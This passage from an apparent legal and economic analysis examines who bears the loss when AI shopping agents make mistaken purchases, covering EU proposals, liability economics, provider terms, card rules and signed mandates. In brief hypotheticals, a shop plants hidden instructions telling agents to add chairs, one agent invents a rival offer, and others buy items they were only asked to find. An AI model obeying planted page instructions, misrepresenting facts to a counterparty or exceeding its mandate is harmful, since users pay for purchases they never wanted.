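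Busch writes that it is unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement or a person must still confirm. An agent that controls a web browser can at least click the right button, but one that orders through a direct connection has no button to click. Courts may not be flexible about this. In a 2022 dispute over unused hotel rooms, the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, regardless of what the rest of the booking page says.

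If an agent's acknowledgement is not enough, the shopper could disown a correct order for four chairs as easily as a mistaken order for eight. She would not have to act within 14 days, and the rule also covers hotel rooms and flights. Shops would have good reason to turn agents away or require customers to confirm orders themselves.

Busch suggests that lawmakers may need to clarify that an agent can acknowledge the obligation to pay. That would let shops rely on agents' orders, but it would also remove one of the few points at which existing law might require a person to see the final price. A confirmation requirement like the one in Article 6 would then matter more.

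### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

In July 2026 Busch urged the European Commission to deal with the most serious gaps in its planned Digital Fairness Act. He wanted clear rules on whether contracts made through agents are valid, on how a consumer acknowledges an obligation to pay, and on traders who manipulate agents. He also noted that existing EU consumer law offers little guidance on who should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong product or exceeds a spending limit.

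The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add nearly 20 obligations for traders. The proposal is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

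Article 10, the provision most relevant to AI agents, would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would apply to any trader with an online interface, whereas the EU's current ban on such designs covers only online platforms. Suppose a shop's page contains hidden instructions for agents to add four more chairs to every order. The shopper never sees the instructions, so they do not deceive her, but a regulator could argue that they distort her economic behaviour because she ends up with a purchase she did not want. The shop would reply that Article 10 protects consumers and that software is not a consumer. The institute's Article 23 avoids this argument by expressly banning interfaces that impair an agent's ability to do its job.

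Other articles would require influencers to label advertising, restrict personalised advertising and pricing, and require games to show the real-money price of their virtual currencies. These provisions regulate how traders treat people but do not determine whether an agent's order is valid or who pays for a mistake.

National contract law would probably still govern those questions. The directive that the proposal would replace does not affect national rules on the formation, validity and effect of contracts, and the proposal keeps most of its substance. A French court and a German court could therefore reach different conclusions about the same order for eight chairs if no one had manipulated the agent.

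A shopper would be in a better position if the shop had broken one of the new rules. Any breach would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, and current EU law lets victims of such practices claim remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. The Commission could also fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements across the EU, but the shopper would receive none of that money.

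A companion proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which contains the withdrawal right and the rule on order buttons. An expert group is also helping the Commission develop model terms for AI contracting. Busch, a member of the group, expects the terms to draw on the UN model law. They could allocate the risk of unexpected purchases between companies that adopt them, but they would not bind a shop that has not agreed to them.

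### Losses without injury or damage

A consumer who has to keep a bad purchase may want the provider to pay. The EU's new Product Liability Directive looks promising at first, because it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people only for certain kinds of harm:

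- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the person does not use for work

A purely financial loss is not on the list, and the directive's introductory text states that such a loss does not trigger liability by itself. The shopper therefore could not use the directive to recover €760 for four unwanted chairs, even if she proved that a programming error caused the order. The definition of a defect would be another obstacle, because it depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect, and few people would call an agent unsafe for buying too many chairs.

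The result could be different if a bad purchase led to physical harm. Suppose a user with a severe nut allergy tells her agent about it, and the agent orders a meal containing nuts. If she becomes ill, she could claim for her injury and for resulting financial losses, such as missed wages. She would still have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her illness, and the provider might blame the restaurant's labelling. She could also have a claim if the agent deleted her family photographs while tidying up old orders.

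Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help the firm whose agent ordered 200 office chairs, or a retail company that lost a sale because Article 22 freed the consumer from the deal. National law may still give these companies a claim based on contract or carelessness. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

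The shopper's contract with the provider is a more natural basis for a claim. According to the interim report, such contracts fall under existing EU directives on digital services and consumer goods. If the agent does not work as the contract promised or as consumers can reasonably expect, she can ask the provider to fix it, and may then be entitled to a price reduction or to end the contract. If the agent costs €20 a month, a price reduction would cover very little of the €760, and if it is free, there is no price to reduce. The digital services directive leaves it to national law whether she can claim the rest as damages.

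## Economic analysis of who should bear the loss

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by how it affects what people do before anything goes wrong. If an agent orders four chairs that its user doesn't want, making the user keep them or the shop take them back only shifts the loss between them. But someone who expects to pay for an agent's next mistake has a reason to prevent it.

### The cheapest way to prevent a mistake

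Economic analysis usually starts by putting the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the person who can prevent the harm most cheaply. Rasmusen (2004), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, applied this idea to human agents who order the wrong goods. In his model, the buyer and the seller can each spend money to make an error less likely. The seller has no reason to take care if the buyer must honour every mistaken order, and the buyer has no reason to take care if every mistake cancels the contract.

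Rasmusen thinks the buyer should usually bear the loss, because the buyer chooses the agent, instructs it and can monitor it. The buyer can also spread the cost of testing an agent over many purchases. But the seller is present when the agent agrees to the deal and can spot some errors with almost no effort. In one of his examples, an agent offers $700 for a refrigerator listed at $400 to get it slightly sooner, and the seller knows that the buyer would not value the speed at $300. Rasmusen would free the buyer from that deal but not from one at $450, since $50 is a plausible price for faster delivery. The buyer would need about the same effort to prevent either overpayment, but the seller can notice the larger one much more easily.

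By that reasoning, a firm should pay if its agent orders 21 chairs instead of 20, but a supplier that ships 200 chairs to a customer with 12 employees should bear the loss. This is an economic argument for legal tests based on what the other side should have known.

Checking can also annoy the people it protects. Rasmusen describes a bank that lent $250,000 to Antigua's ambassador to the United Nations, supposedly to refurbish the embassy. The ambassador put the money into a casino. One judge argued that the bank should not be expected to verify the ambassador's authority, because foreign governments do not welcome such questions. Similarly, a firm that uses an agent to save time will not want a phone call about every order.

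AI agents add a third party, the provider, to Rasmusen's buyer and seller. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out that users may be unable to find or repair an agent's defects. That favours making the provider pay. But providers cannot anticipate how customers will use their agents, and do not want to take on a risk they cannot measure. Gabison and Xian therefore want legislators and courts to clarify who is liable, so that providers and users can divide the risk by contract.

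The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain easily will shift a risk to whoever handles it best, wherever the law first puts it. Rasmusen explains that this works badly between buyer and seller because they would have to negotiate through the same agent whose errors are the problem. A user and a provider do have a direct contract, although few consumers can change its terms.

### Strict liability and liability for carelessness

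Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm they cause however careful they were, while under fault-based liability they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. A user who must honour everything their agent agrees to is in much the same position as someone strictly liable.

*The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) compares the two standards for AI accidents outside contract, but the same incentives apply to bad deals. Strict liability is simpler for courts, which don't have to decide how much care would have been right. It also discourages activities that cause more harm than they are worth even when people are careful. But when both sides can influence the risk, victims who can recover everything have little reason to protect themselves, a problem economists call double moral hazard. Strict liability may also discourage useful AI if some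 of the benefits go to people who pay nothing for them.

Fault-based liability leaves the victim with the losses that reasonable care would not have prevented, so both sides have a reason to be careful. But the court has to know what reasonable care means for a system whose individual errors nobody can predict. Buiten and colleagues suggest using error rates. If the best achievable error rate was 1% and the actual rate was 5%, carelessness accounts for four-fifths of the errors, so a company that causes €1 million of harm should pay €800,000. They acknowledge that courts will rarely have such figures.

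*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the companies and people behind AI should be judged by objective standards, such as reasonable care in design and use, and that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with software. For contracts, this leads to the same result as section 14 of UETA. The chair firm could not object that nobody there knew about the order, but it could still plead that the supplier should have noticed the mistake. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) also criticises scholars who assume that opaque and unpredictable AI makes existing liability rules inadequate.

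A badly chosen test of fault can make users less careful. Kolt quotes a warning that if liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control someone has over it, operators can avoid liability by controlling it less. He would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it. These may be different parties, since a small provider may be able to fix its agent but not to compensate thousands of users.

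### A worked example

Suppose that one agent's order in 100 contains an error that wastes €400 on transport, storage and reselling goods at a discount. The average loss is €4 per deal. The supplier's normal profit on an unwanted sale is not part of the €400, because it is a gain to the supplier as well as a cost to the user. Three precautions are available:

- An employee of the user can check every order before it goes out. This costs €6 per deal and stops 90% of the loss.
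- The counterparty can have its software question odd orders. This costs €0.50 per deal and stops 60%.
- The provider can improve the agent so that it compares each order with the mandate. This fix costs €1 per deal and stops 70%.

| Precaution | Cost per deal | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0.00 | €4.00 | €4.00 |
| User's check | €6.00 | €0.40 | €6.40 |
| Counterparty's check | €0.50 | €1.60 | €2.10 |
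| Provider's fix | €1.00 | €1.20 | €2.20 |
| Counterparty's check and provider's fix | €1.50 | €0.48 | €1.98 |

The user's check stops the most errors but costs more than all the losses it is meant to prevent. If only one party acts, it should be the counterparty. Having the provider act as well is slightly better if the two precautions work independently. In that case, 40% of the €4 loss gets past the counterparty's check and 30% of that gets past the provider's fix, which leaves 12%, or €0.48.

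### Four rules compared

Assume that each party takes a precaution only if it saves that party money, and that anyone who owes compensation pays it.

If the user is always bound, the user bears the whole €4 loss but won't take a precaution, because it would cost €6 and save only €3.60. The counterparty and the provider bear none of the loss, so they have no reason to take precautions unless the user pays the provider for the fix, which would cost €1 and save the user €2.80 per deal.

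If the user is not liable whenever the counterparty should have known of the error, a counterparty that doesn't check bears the 60% of the loss that a check would have prevented, or €2.40 per deal. It will therefore spend €0.50 on a check. The user still bears the remaining €1.60, so it is just worth paying the provider €1 for a fix that saves a further €1.12.

If the user is bound but can recover the full loss from the provider, the provider bears the €4 and installs the fix. The counterparty has no reason to check, and the user has less reason to write clear instructions.

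The last rule caps the user's liability, in this example at €100 per deal, and leaves the rest of the €400 loss with the counterparty. This addresses the blank-cheque problem most directly, because the user knows the maximum loss in advance. The counterparty now bears an average loss of €3, so it will check. The user's average loss falls to €0.40, so the user would not pay €1 for the fix.

The table shows the resulting total cost per deal.

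| Rule | User cannot buy the fix | User can buy the fix |
|---|---|---|
| User always bound | €4.00, no precaution | €2.20, provider's fix |
| User free if the counterparty should have known | €2.10, counterparty's check | €1.98, both |
| User bound, with recourse to the provider | €2.20, provider's fix | €2.20, provider's fix |
| User's liability capped at €100 | €2.10, counterparty's check | €2.10, counterparty's check |

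No other cap would do better, because the counterparty would need to bear at least 69% of the loss to make its precaution worthwhile and the user at least 89%, which adds up to more than the whole loss. Rasmusen and Buiten et al. both make the general point that simply splitting a loss leaves each party with too little reason to prevent it. A rule that bases liability on whether each party took care avoids the problem, because a careless party then pays for all the loss its carelessness caused.

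Combining two of the rules achieves the €1.98 without bargaining. The counterparty pays for errors it should have noticed, and the provider reimburses the user for the rest. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a related division, in which the provider is liable for actions outside the agent's authority and the user is liable for giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding warnings. However, its formal model does not produce a unique liability rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that exempting any party that could reduce the harm encourages that party to invest too little in doing so. It objects that the person who approves the final step may be liable while the designer of the faulty component is not.

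*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) casts some doubt on what recourse adds. It considers one provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates its fee with each business. The businesses bear the cost of accidents and can spend more on safety themselves. Because a safer model is worth more to them, the provider can recover part of its spending through higher fees. It may still spend too little, because it does not receive the full benefit.

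Tsoy finds that making the provider liable leads to a similar outcome. In the worked example too, users who can pay for the fix get it whether they or the provider bear the loss. But this depends on customers recognising a safer agent and paying more for it. The employees in Anthropic's market barely noticed whether they had a strong or a weak agent, so recourse should matter more for people like them than for Tsoy's travel agencies.

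### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the agent saves its user €5 of work per deal. If checking each order costs €6, the user would be better off buying the chairs without an agent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that people who are fully liable for their agents will control them so tightly that the agents become less useful. Reviewing only the largest 5% of orders is more promising, and lowers the average cost to €0.30 per deal. If those orders account for half the loss, the review prevents €1.80 of it.

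The average loss is also uncertain, since error rates in experiments varied widely between models and tasks. With the same precautions, the best response changes as follows:

- Below about €0.83 per deal, no precaution is worth its cost.
- Between €0.83 and €3.57, only the counterparty should check.
- Between €3.57 and about €56, the counterparty should check and the provider should install the fix.
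- Above €56, the user should check as well.

The case for requiring at least one of the counterparty and the provider to act is much stronger than the case for requiring both. An average of €4 is only just inside the range where both should act, and that result also depends on their catching different errors. If the counterparty's check caught only errors that the provider's fix would have stopped anyway, using both would cost €2.70, more than either alone.

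The counterparty's check is cheap only if it rarely interrupts the user. If the supplier phoned about every order and each call took up €2 worth of the user's time, the total cost would rise from €2.10 to €4.10, slightly worse than doing nothing. When courts ask what a supplier should have noticed, they should therefore expect it to question strange orders but not to confirm ordinary ones.

Recourse also fails if the provider cannot pay. Suppose a faulty update causes errors in one order in ten, and users place a million orders before anyone repairs it. If the losses come to €40 million, a provider with €5 million can pay only an eighth of them. A provider that expects to pay less than about 36% of its users' losses has no financial reason to spend €1 on the fix, even when nobody else is checking. Disclaimers in its contracts can have the same effect by limiting what it owes. Buiten and colleagues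 also warn that strict liability could bankrupt start-ups, or stop people from founding or funding them.

Caps have a different weakness, which is that they can make it profitable for users to let their agents make more errors. Suppose a user can save €1 per deal by telling the agent to ask fewer questions, but this doubles the number of errors. With the counterparty's check in place, the average loss per deal rises from €1.60 to €3.20. A user who bears the whole loss would refuse, because the extra €1.60 exceeds the saving. A user with the €100 cap pays only €0.40 of the increase and comes out €0.60 ahead, while the counterparty pays the other €1.20.

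*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a conditional cap on liability that would discourage some of this. In its model, the business that deploys an agent puts up a bond, which is money it forfeits if the agent causes verified harm. The business's liability is capped at the bond while the agent stays within its authorised limits, but is unlimited if the agent exceeds them. The cap therefore protects the business when permitted actions turn out badly, but it would do little for the chair firm, whose agent exceeded its limits by ordering 200 chairs. A cap that depended on the user's own conduct, such as setting a sensible spending limit, would fit that case better.

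### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require providers to buy liability insurance, as they do with car owners. Users would then be more likely to be compensated, and a single large claim would be less likely to bankrupt a small provider. But Buiten and colleagues caution that mandatory insurance weakens providers' incentive to prevent harm, because the insurer pays the claims.

How much insurance weakens a provider's incentive to make the fix depends on the premium. In the worked example, when the counterparty checks, the fix reduces the expected loss from €1.60 to €0.48 per deal. An insurer that can verify the fix could therefore lower its premium by up to €1.12 per deal, enough to cover the €1 the fix costs the provider. If every provider pays the same premium, a provider that makes the fix saves nothing. Insuring providers therefore makes more sense than insuring each user, because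 an insurer can test one system that handles a million deals more cheaply than it can inspect thousands of users.

Insurance works best when losses happen independently. If 1,000 firms each place one order with a 1% chance of a €400 error, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If all the firms use the same model and an update makes it misread quantities, the insurer could face 1,000 claims, or €400,000, at once. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents' errors might be more correlated than people's.

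Correlated failures also make it harder to choose a liability standard. Buiten and colleagues prefer strict liability for rare failures that harm many people at once, because courts would struggle to calculate the right level of care. But these failures are the most likely to leave a provider unable to pay.

*Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers might have to buy insurance or post a bond before they receive certification. A bond keeps the provider's own money at stake, but it ties up capital that a start-up may not have. *The Agent Economy* proposes starting with liability for the people who create or operate agents, then gradually moving towards insurance and cryptocurrency collateral. Rachum Twaig (2020), writing about robots that use AI, doubts that strict liability, negligence or no-fault compulsory insurance is adequate on its own.

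Compulsory insurance would be harder to justify for users of AI agents than for drivers. Drivers have to insure partly because they can injure strangers who never agreed to deal with them, whereas a supplier can refuse an agent's order or ask a question before shipping.

### Consumers and large firms

A company that makes 100,000 purchases a year can spend €50,000 on testing its agent, or €0.50 per purchase. For a consumer who makes 20 purchases a year, the same test would cost €2,500 per purchase. The company can also negotiate with its provider and absorb an occasional €400 error. This supports holding large firms to most of their agents' deals, with an exception for mistakes that the other side should have noticed.

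Consumers have fewer ways to prevent errors and less money to cover them. *Product liability for defective AI* (Buiten, 2024) proposes that the legal standard for a defective product should reflect how much the producer and the user each know about the risk and can control it. This suggests that the provider should bear the loss for most consumers. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* takes a similar view of financial and legal AI, where the developer or adviser may be the cheapest cost avoider, and supports strict liability when such a system fails to carry out a task properly.

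On this analysis, the European Law Institute's Article 22 looks less attractive for the order of eight dining chairs. The shop could not have spotted the mistake, so making the shop bear the loss would not prevent another, whereas making the provider pay could. The shop might claim the money back from the provider, but recovering a few hundred euros could easily cost more than that.

Higher standards for providers can also have side effects. Kolt considers holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, as the law does with human experts. He fears that companies such as OpenAI and Google would respond by not building specialised agents, leaving the work to firms with less money and less reliable products.

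The counterparty's size also matters. A large online shop may be able to check orders for €0.50 each, but a carpenter who has to read each one might need €5 of working time. The total would then be €6.60 per deal, more than the €4 loss without any check. A large firm whose agent orders 200 chairs from that carpenter should therefore find it harder to argue that the carpenter ought to have noticed the mistake. The 12-person chair firm is closer to the consumer because it cannot afford much testing or negotiate with its provider, but most consumer law does not protect it.

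## Contract terms, payment rules and technical limits on authority

Companies can settle many of these questions by contract without waiting for courts or legislators. A provider's terms largely determine what a user can recover after a bad purchase, and card rules determine whether a bank will reverse the payment. Firms trading with each other can also agree in advance which of their agents' orders will be binding.

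### What providers accept responsibility for

OpenAI offers personal agents called dots, which can buy things for their users. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an update on 30 September 2026 made users liable for these agents' transactions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) now state, "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." They also require users to set suitable limits, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider.

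The clause does not distinguish between purchases a user requested and purchases a user had ruled out. If an agent bought eggs when the user had only asked it to find them, as happened to Geoffrey Fowler, the user would apparently be responsible for the purchase.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit what individual users in the United States could claim from the company. OpenAI supplies its services "as is", excludes indirect losses and caps its total liability at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Users also agree to check the system's output, with human review where appropriate, before they use it. That requirement is reasonable for a chatbot's answer but hard to meet when an agent acts on its own output.

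Other providers have similar terms. Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* compares the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 2026. All four put most of the risk on the user, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. Google capped its liability at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever was greater, and xAI, which makes Grok, at $100 or the fees paid.

OpenAI's and xAI's business terms also state that the provider is not the customer's agent. The software can still commit the customer to a purchase, but the clause helps the provider avoid the duties of loyalty and care that a human agent would owe. If a business's AI agent overpaid because the provider had an arrangement with a more expensive seller, the business would therefore find it harder to argue that the provider had breached a duty of loyalty.

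ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes a cap of 12 months' fees on what business customers can recover. If the chair firm paid its provider €50 a month under such a term, it could recover at most €600 of its €34,000 overspend, or less than 2%.

Clifford Chance argue that the cap is only part of the problem for businesses. Suppliers of AI systems often exclude lost profits and consequential losses, the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. If they promise to cover claims by outsiders, the promise is usually limited to intellectual property claims. In case 2, if the chair supplier sued the firm over the invented rival offer, the firm would probably have to pay any damages itself. The firm might also need the agent's logs to show the chair supplier what it had asked for, but older contracts may not entitle it to see them.

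Providers can reasonably answer that nobody can insure every customer against a €34,000 mistake for €50 a month. The customer also decides what the agent may do. Clifford Chance acknowledge a trade-off between the price of a system and a fair division of liability, and expect suppliers to offer better terms as the market matures. Large customers can already try to negotiate higher caps, but a 12-person firm with a standard subscription probably cannot.

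### What the law lets providers exclude

OpenAI's limits on its liability apply only as far as local law allows. California law, which governs its American terms, does not let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. That could help a user whose provider had lied about favouring certain shops, but an ordinary mistaken order involves neither fraud nor wilful injury.

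Under English law, a business that limits its liability to another business in its standard terms generally has to show that the limit is reasonable. Judges consider factors such as the parties' bargaining power and whether either could have bought insurance. In the EU and the UK, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. OpenAI has separate terms for users in Europe.

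Even if a court struck out a cap, the user would still need grounds for a claim against the provider. The chair firm would have to prove that the provider had been careless or that the agent was worse than the contract promised. A provider that had promised very little would have a good defence.

Users may struggle to recover small losses. American consumers who use ChatGPT must take most disputes to individual arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They can still use a small claims court, but they cannot join a class action. ConductAtlas has counted 561 arbitration provisions across 197 online platforms, and gives the example of an agent that overcharges by $2 per transaction. Over a million purchases, users would lose $2 million, but none would have a claim worth pursuing alone.

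### Draft terms for firms that trade with each other

A provider's terms do not bind the chair supplier, so the firm and the supplier need their own agreement about strange orders. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses for this purpose. The text, dated 28 May 2026, is a working draft from a joint project of the European Law Institute (ELI) and UNCITRAL, and ELI's governing bodies have not approved it. Two firms could put the clauses in a framework contract, or an online marketplace could include them in its rules.

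The basic rule is that each firm bears the legal effects of what its own agent does. The parties can then make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which the draft defines in three alternative ways:

- Definition A covers actions outside the parameters or purposes set out in the contract between the two firms.
- Definition B covers actions that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the type of system and what the contract allows it to do.
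- Definition C covers actions that depart from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract.

The choice of definition matters in case 3, where the agent placed three orders of €3,800 each although the firm wanted only 20 chairs. Under definition A, none of the orders is unexpected if the framework contract allows agents to order office furniture for up to €4,000 at a time. Under definition C, the second and third orders are unexpected because they depart from the firm's objective. Under definition B, the firm would have to argue that nobody would reasonably expect an agent to repeat an order it had just completed.

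The draft also has four options for who is bound:

| Option | Effect of an unexpected outcome | Role of notice |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user is not bound | None |
| B | The user is bound unless the other firm agrees to release it | The user must object promptly |
| C | The user is not bound but may accept the action | The user must promptly report either choice |
| D | The user can avoid being bound | The user stays bound if it does not give prompt notice |

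Option B needs no separate definition because it has its own test of what the user could reasonably expect, but it gives the user little more than a right to ask.

Suppose the firms in case 3 chose definition C, and the agent placed all three orders on a Friday evening. Under Option A, the buyer owes €3,800 for the first 20 chairs. The other two orders do not bind it, even if it says nothing until all 60 chairs arrive.

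Under Option D, the firm gets the same result only if it acts promptly. If the office manager reads the three confirmations on Monday morning and writes to the supplier at once, the supplier may still be able to stop the lorry. If the firm does nothing for two weeks, it will probably owe the full €11,400. The draft does not define "promptly", so the firms would be wise to agree on a deadline in hours.

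Option D warns the supplier earlier than Option A and requires very little work from the firm, since reading confirmations is easier than checking every order in advance. But Options C and D both let the firm speculate on the price. If chairs rose from €190 to €210, the firm could keep the two unwanted orders and gain €800, by accepting them under Option C or by staying silent under Option D. If the price fell, it could reject them. Having to give prompt notice limits the time for this speculation, although Option C does not specify what happens if the notice is late.

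Unlike Article 8 of the UN model law, none of these options depends on whether the supplier knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. Under definition C, even a limit the supplier could not see might free the firm from the deal, whereas outsiders can normally ignore secret limits on an agent's authority. The supplier would at least have agreed to this risk and could charge for it.

The draft also gives the supplier some protection by requiring each firm to warrant that its agent's settings match the parameters in their contract. If the contract limited total spending to €4,000 but the chair firm's software capped only each order, the firm would have broken that promise. It might then owe the supplier's delivery costs as damages, even if the extra orders did not bind it.

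### When a bank has to reverse a payment

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit consumers' losses from unauthorised payments, often to $50, but a payment made by an AI agent in error will rarely count as unauthorised.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. This doesn't cover transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or another means of access. The consumer is liable for that person's payments, even those beyond what the two agreed, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Regulation Z similarly doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the person making it has actual, implied or apparent authority.

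*Martin v. American Express* (1978), a dispute over a human agent's spending, shows how strict this can be. A man lent his credit card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, more than ten times the limit and a larger overspend in proportion than the order for 200 chairs. An Alabama appeals court held that the charges were authorised because the cardholder had handed over the card voluntarily.

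Neither regulation mentions AI agents, and ConductAtlas asks whether linking a card authorises whatever an agent then buys. The consumer's position is weak under either of the main legal theories, because the consumer made the payment if the agent is a tool, and gave it the means to pay if it is more like a human helper. Fowler could argue that he never meant to give his agent the means to pay, because he had forgotten that the delivery service held his card details. But he had logged the agent in to the account, and if he kept the eggs, he benefited from the purchase.

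The user has a better case if a criminal steals the card details from the agent and spends the money directly. The regulations do not address the situation in between, where a dishonest shop plants hidden instructions that cause the user's own agent to make the payment.

Cardholders can also dispute a charge when a shop fails to deliver what it agreed to supply, but this does not help when the shop has sent exactly what the agent ordered. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for at most $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It has authority to make every payment, and every business delivers what it sold.

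### What the card networks changed in 2026

Visa's framework for payments by AI agents dates from 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* reports that Visa's rules hold the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The rules also require defined payment instructions, identity checks and an acknowledgement of responsibility from the cardholder.

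Companies must keep order confirmations for 120 days, but these show only what the agent bought, not why. TinyFish adds that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public guides contain a dispute code for agents' errors. If an agent with permission to spend "under $500 at travel merchants" books the wrong $450 flight, the bank has to file the complaint under a code meant for something else.

Visa has run live purchases by AI agents in Europe in which a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device) links each payment to a verified user and an explicit instruction. This makes it harder for a stranger to use the card, but the user's own agent can still misread the instruction.

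According to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*, Chargebacks911 has warned that existing dispute rules assume a person decided to buy. The company sells dispute-handling services, so it has an interest in the subject, but the lack of a code for agents' errors supports its point.

American Express has gone further than its rivals by promising to cover some of these errors itself, a plan that Fortune (2026) reported in April. In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express limits the promise to US credit cards and to agents registered with the company. The agent must send American Express a record, authenticated by the cardholder, of what the cardholder wanted. If the purchase differs from that record, the cardholder must first try to return it, where possible. American Express then covers the full price and other reasonable charges.

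A shopper who authenticated a request for "four dining chairs for at most $800" would have a good claim if her agent bought eight. She might have no claim if she asked for "really nice" chairs and got ugly ones, because American Express may refuse claims that depend on subjective wishes. In the holiday example, it would be easy to verify that the agent booked the wrong weekend, but the distance to the beach would count only if the family had specified it.

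This arrangement protects both the shopper and a shop that is not at fault. It also gives American Express a reason to keep unreliable agents off its register. In November 2026, Kiplinger described American Express as the only card provider offering such protection, but the company refers to the protection as something for "the future" and lists the specification for registering agents as unfinished. Users should check that the cover has started before they rely on it.

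OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on 13 November 2026 for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. It is the company's second attempt at agent payments, after it shelved an earlier checkout inside ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) says that before every purchase the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves it with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network supplies a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

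The review screen would have stopped the purchase of Fowler's eggs, but it also creates evidence against a user who approves without looking. If the screen shows eight chairs and the shopper presses her finger to the phone, she has approved buying eight. OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that users keep their cards' existing protections for eligible disputes with businesses, but those protections do not clearly cover an agent's poor judgement.

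Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI hopes to let users delegate more over time. Wagman thinks this is right, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster. But once users approve an instruction instead of the specific items to be bought, somebody has to be able to prove what the instruction was.

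### How a signed mandate works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a set of technical rules for creating that proof. It uses digital signatures, which let others check who approved a record and whether anyone has altered it since. In the design Google announced in September 2025, the firm's purchase of chairs would work as follows:

1. The firm tells its agent what it wants. The agent turns the request into a structured record, called an intent mandate, for 20 office chairs at no more than €4,000.
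2. If nobody will be available to approve the final order, the firm signs this record in advance.
3. The agent finds a supplier, which prepares and signs a basket listing the goods and the price.
4. If someone at the firm is available, that person reviews the basket and signs it too. Otherwise, the agent can go ahead once the basket meets the conditions in the intent mandate.
5. A separate payment mandate informs the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether a person was present.

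After a dispute, the parties can compare the records. In case 1 the intent mandate would show 20 chairs and the basket 200, so the error would be obvious. In case 3 each basket would match the mandate, and the parties would find the problem only if they checked whether the firm's agent had already used that mandate. In case 2 all the signatures would be valid, because none of them covers what the agent told the supplier about a rival.

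The records are reliable only if the agent records the original request correctly. If the firm asks for "20 chairs for 10 rooms", meaning 20 in total, and the agent records 200, a manager who signs without reading creates strong evidence that the firm wanted 200.

Wagman's main criticism is that permission to spend money differs from permission to make judgements for the user. A signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or was free of outside incentives. The family's $5,000 limit would not show whether they preferred a cheaper flight to a hotel near the beach. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions, such as requiring the agent to ask before buying anything non-refundable. That would prevent some disputes, although listing every preference might take the user as much work as booking the holiday.

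One company's records can also lack information that another company holds. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, and the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy. Both records are accurate, but the retailer never received that instruction. It saw only an access token, a digital pass that the user may have approved weeks earlier.

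The article recommends a signed record that links the user's account, the agent and the specific task, with a check before each action. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would be a step toward this. It would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, and would direct the US standards agency NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority. It would not expressly require records that link the provider, the shop and the payment service.

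### Registered and provable authority

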